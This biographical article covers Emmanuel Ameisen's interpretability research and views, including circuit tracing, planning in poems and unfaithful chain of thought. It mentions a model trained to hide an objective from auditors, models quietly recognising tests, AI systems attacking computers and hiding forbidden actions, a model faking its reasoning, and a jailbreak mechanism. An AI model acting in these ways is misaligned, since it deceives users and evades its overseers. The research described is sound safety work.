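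Ameisen had a smaller part in the 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists him eighth among the study's many authors, after Samuel Marks and Johannes Treutlein, who developed the main model studied. The researchers trained this model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, then tested whether an audit could uncover it. Lindsey and the circuit-tracing team used the same model for one of the case studies in their companion paper.

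In October 2025, Ameisen, Gurnee and others published a paper on how Haiku predicts where to break a line. In fixed-width text, the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, which is difficult because it processes tokens rather than individual characters. The researchers found that the model keeps a running count of characters, represents it as a position along a curve, and uses attention to compare that position with the line width. A continuous count is an awkward fit for a method designed to find separate concepts, and the transcoder had divided it among a family of features.

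Anthropic used circuit tracing in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one case that looked like deception, the circuit suggested a simpler cause. This is a promising use of the method, because a false statement reads the same whether a model meant to mislead or made a mistake, and developers would need to fix the two differently. But the graphs leave out so much that a circuit with no sign of deception can't prove there was none.

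The same audit used a newer method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described that May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns Claude's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Ameisen is the seventh of 20 authors, and the first three share the main credit.

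Such descriptions are much quicker to read than an attribution graph, but they don't trace how one concept led to another. The same is true of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced an improved version of the lens in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026.

These tools suit the team's recent turn toward immediate safety work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey gave several reasons for Anthropic's decision. One is that developers may soon learn less from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or alongside its answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems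 without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wrote that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the team has recently put significant effort into these investigations.

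## Public views on how language models work and why to study them

Ameisen explained his views most fully in two podcast interviews in 2025. One was with Latent Space, soon after the circuit-tracing papers came out. The other was O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, hosted by Ben Lorica and released in October.

Ameisen told Lorica that language models are "almost grown". Engineers show a model tasks, and training adjusts its parameters, often billions of them, until it does the tasks well, without anyone writing down what it should do in each case. The resulting model works, but the engineers can't explain how. His team therefore studies a model a bit like biologists study a mouse, by looking at which parts become active in different situations and switching a part off to see what changes.

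### Thinking beyond the next token

Ameisen disagrees with the common belief that language models consider only one token at a time because they are trained to predict the next one. Knowing where a sentence is going helps to predict its next word, so a model could learn to look ahead even though it isn't directly trained to. He hadn't assumed that models do this, and he called the team's finding that they do "a pretty big update" for him.

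The evidence comes from rhyming poems. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet and used an attribution graph to see what happened before it wrote the second. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, features for the sound of the rhyme activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Haiku normally ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it used "habit", and when they suppressed both, it used a poorer rhyme.

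That could mean only that the features control the last word, so the researchers also inserted an unrelated word. After the line "The silver moon cast a gentle light", Haiku would normally write "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they suppressed "night" and added "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Haiku had changed the whole line to suit the new ending, rather than writing "Illuminating the peaceful green", which would have made little sense.

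The team also had Haiku write roughly ten versions of the line for each planned word. When they inserted "green" as the planned word in the rabbit poem, one version had the rabbit evading a farmer "so youthful and green", and another had it escaping from a garden. The planned word therefore affected the range of lines Haiku might write, not only the most likely one. Ameisen's colleague Joshua Batson told Lawfare that nobody had instructed the model to plan ahead in poetry.

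These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that models consider only the next token, because a change at the line break altered words several tokens later in a sensible way. Ameisen went further in the O'Reilly interview, saying that models look several tokens ahead "a lot of the time" and presumably a few sentences ahead. The poems don't show that, since each one involves a single line. Rhyme is also an unusually easy case because it limits the possible endings in advance, while in ordinary prose the model often has no particular word to aim for.

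Ameisen also rejects the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that recombine text they have seen without understanding it. One of his reasons is that models share concepts between languages. A model that only matched patterns in text would presumably need separate patterns for French and English. When the team asked for the opposite of "hot" in several languages, many of the same features were active in the model's middle layers. Larger models shared more features between languages, though the shared features had stronger connections to English output.

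In his other main example, the team described a patient's symptoms to Haiku and asked it to name the next test to run in one word, so that it couldn't write down any intermediate steps. The features for the symptoms activated features for two possible diseases, and these activated features for a test that would help tell the diseases apart. When the researchers suppressed the features for the more likely disease, Haiku suggested a test related to the other one.

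Some people who read the same results told Ameisen they saw only a lot of heuristics, or rules of thumb, mashed together. One such rule might be that high blood pressure makes one disease more likely and another less likely. He acknowledged that this is partly "in the eye of the beholder", but said people now know something about how the model works, so they can decide for themselves whether it's impressive and whether they would trust it with medical questions.

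The heuristics view is hard to refute, partly because "heuristics" could also describe much of what doctors do. A better test would be to give the model unfamiliar combinations of symptoms. If it only has rules of thumb for common cases, it should do much worse on unfamiliar ones. The experiment shows that Haiku used possible diagnoses as a step toward its answer, but not how well that step would work for a patient unlike those in its training data.

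### Trusting what a model writes about its reasoning

Ameisen doesn't believe that long written chains of thought make interpretability unnecessary. When models that produce them became popular, his team joked that they did, since "the model just tells you what it's doing". His best counterexample is a math problem.

The researchers asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23423, and said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine. Without a hint, its guesses are scattered between −1 and 1, the range that cosines can take. With the hint, it wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8, which multiplied by 5 gives 4. The attribution graph showed that Haiku had got the 0.8 by taking the suggested answer and working backwards:

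4 / 5 = 0.8

Haiku's written steps went from the cosine to the answer, but its computation ran in the opposite direction, and this wasn't in the response. Checking the figures might not have revealed it either, because the true cosine of 23423, if that is in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

Haiku's explanation of how it adds was also wrong. When the researchers asked, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one, but the graphs showed that it used parallel paths.

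Written reasoning may still be useful. The interpretability researcher David Bau told Persuasion that most people consider it "somewhat of a window" into the model, though one to treat with some skepticism. The cosine problem is also a special case, because Haiku couldn't do the calculation and had a suggested answer to fall back on. When a model needs to write down intermediate results to solve a problem, the text is more likely to reflect what it did. Ameisen claims only that people can't always trust written reasoning. He applied this to reasoning models in the O'Reilly interview, just after saying that the team hadn't studied in depth how they differ from other models.

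On Latent Space, Sapra suspected that fine-tuning teaches models to go along with whatever the user says, because developers reward answers that people like. Ameisen disagreed and bet $100 that the behavior already exists after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. Math problems in that text mostly come with correct answers, so a model can predict the next token well by reusing an answer that has already appeared, without learning to compute difficult cosines. He expected planning in poems to exist after pretraining too, since anticipating a rhyme helps a model predict the line leading up to it.

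To win the money, somebody would have to show that a fine-tuned model does this and that the same model did not do it before fine-tuning. The other host suggested trying Qwen 3, an open model whose developers had released both versions. Ameisen agreed to pay on those terms.

If he is right about pretraining, his use of "lie" for the cosine answer is misleading. The model would have learned to use hints because they help predict math text, not to deceive anyone. The user still gets a false account of the calculation, but developers looking for the cause should examine both fine-tuning and what pretraining rewards.

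Sapra also pointed out that models don't accept every hint, and that a good model will ignore a user's claim that three times four is 26. Ameisen replied that a model often has several circuits working on a problem at once. One might do the multiplication while another copies the number from earlier in the text, and the answer depends on which has more influence. He guessed that some well-known mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, happen when the wrong circuit has slightly more influence, but the team hadn't checked.

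Future models may also produce less written reasoning to check. Lindsey noted in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Understanding models before relying on them

In 2018, Ameisen advised teams to try to understand a model before releasing it. At Anthropic, he has argued more broadly that people's understanding of models should keep up with how much they use them. He expected Claude to eventually write code, review it, and put it into production. As models take on more work like this, he said, it gets "scarier and scarier to know nothing about them".

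He asked listeners to imagine giving a car to someone in the 1500s. That person could learn that one pedal makes it go and another makes it stop, but wouldn't know if it was faulty and would explode above 60 miles an hour. People understand real cars because people designed them. Developers make language models without knowing how they work, and rely on tests instead. But a model might score well because it has learned a general skill or because the questions were in its training data.

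Ameisen said that looking inside a model could help researchers decide, for example, whether to trust its arithmetic or have it always use a calculator. He also described a case in which a user had tricked Claude into explaining how to make a bomb. The team found that Claude kept going partly because it tended to finish a sentence before refusing. They correctly predicted that preventing it from ending the sentence would make the trick work better.

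People can find many problems without interpretability. For example, testing a car at higher and higher speeds from a safe distance could reveal a fault in it. One of the hosts asked whether interpretability would have helped OpenAI catch a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Ameisen doubted that it was necessary, because the flattery was obvious to anyone who talked to the model. His argument for interpretability is stronger for faults that appear only in situations nobody thought to test, or that a model might hide during tests.

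Ameisen told O'Reilly that he hopes interpretability will become something like a debugger, the tool programmers use to inspect a running program. A programmer who finds a wrong value can correct it, but researchers who find a mistake inside a model generally have to retrain it on different examples and hope it learns the right lesson. He compared this to studying a child's brain when the only possible treatment is to change what the child learns at school.

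In October 2025, when Lorica asked what other developers could do with the research, he said that nothing was ready to improve the products they were building, though he hoped that might change within six months or a year. His advice on adapting models was what he would have said before he studied them from the inside. He said teams should write down about 100 examples of what they do and don't want, which takes an afternoon, then work on the prompt and the information they give the model, and fine-tune only if everything else fails.

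Researchers also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to start with a specific safety problem and use experiments to measure their progress on it. Their approach is compatible with Ameisen's concern about deployment, but it doesn't require a full account of how a model works. In terms of his car analogy, someone could look for whatever makes the car explode without learning how the whole engine works.

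The view at Anthropic has moved in that direction since these interviews. In 2025, Ameisen described interpretability as long-term research and said his team did most of the exploration itself. Lindsey now writes that safety work needs interpretability immediately, to catch misaligned behavior during training and deployment and to anticipate how training will affect a model. That is closer to the debugger Ameisen hoped for, but it mainly serves the people who build Claude rather than the developers Lorica asked about.

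### Publishing the research

A Latent Space host asked whether Anthropic had considered keeping the circuit-tracing papers private. Future models will probably train on the papers, and could learn from them that researchers examine models' internals and how to avoid detection. Ameisen said this was a real risk and a regular topic over dinner. Anthropic had already taken a similar risk by publishing a study that explained how to make a model with a hidden objective and how auditors caught it. Ameisen said taking part in that audit was some of the most fun he'd had at the company.

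He favored publishing interpretability research because he thinks the field is important, progress is possible, and more people should work on it. He thought the number of people who take it seriously could make a real difference within two years. He distinguished this from publishing methods for building more capable models, which could leave less time to solve safety problems. When the hosts asked whether Anthropic should share more about how it trains Claude, he said the decision was above his pay grade.

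The risk may grow as models become better at using the text they were trained on. Anthropic has since found signs that Claude sometimes recognizes a test without saying so, which makes the host's question less hypothetical. But a model could learn to do this from many sources other than the interpretability papers, so the finding isn't evidence that those papers did harm.

Ameisen also thinks the papers' elaborate presentation is worth the effort. The team drew each diagram individually, and he spent a lot of time aligning arrows. At one meeting, somebody asked who had joined the team at least partly because one of its papers had impressed them, and everyone raised a hand. The response is encouraging, but it came only from people the papers had won over, and it left out readers who gave up on the very long papers.

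### Entering the field without a PhD

One of the hosts said that people tend to assume research requires a PhD. Ameisen replied that it had perhaps never been easier to enter the field without one. He thought much of the work depended on engineering skill, and he had seen people at Anthropic apply that skill after moving to a completely different team.

When Ameisen joined the interpretability team, its best-known results came from models with only one or two layers, and he wondered whether the methods would ever work on a full-size model. Scaling them up took a lot of work but succeeded. He told newcomers that the field still had plenty of obvious gaps, and that if something in one of the papers looked dumb, they were probably right.

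For a first project, Ameisen suggested choosing a small open model, asking it a strange question, and looking at what happens inside. Some of the team's questions began this way. He speaks French and English, and wondered why Claude seemed to have a slightly different personality in each. He told O'Reilly that the quality he most respects in engineers is stubbornness in finding the cause of a bug, however deep they have to look, and encouraged developers to bring the same "curiosity and tenacity" to language models.

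This advice is encouraging but somewhat optimistic. Ameisen's biographies list no PhD, but he had graduate degrees, years of machine learning experience and a job at Anthropic before he switched. The people he has seen move easily between teams had also already passed the company's hiring process. Someone starting alone with a laptop can study the same open models but has no colleagues to tell them which results to believe.

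His prediction about Claude writing code complicates the advice further. If AI does most of the engineering, building experiments quickly will be less of an advantage, and choosing a good question will matter more. Ameisen listed interpreting results correctly among the hard parts of research, and that skill should stay valuable longer.
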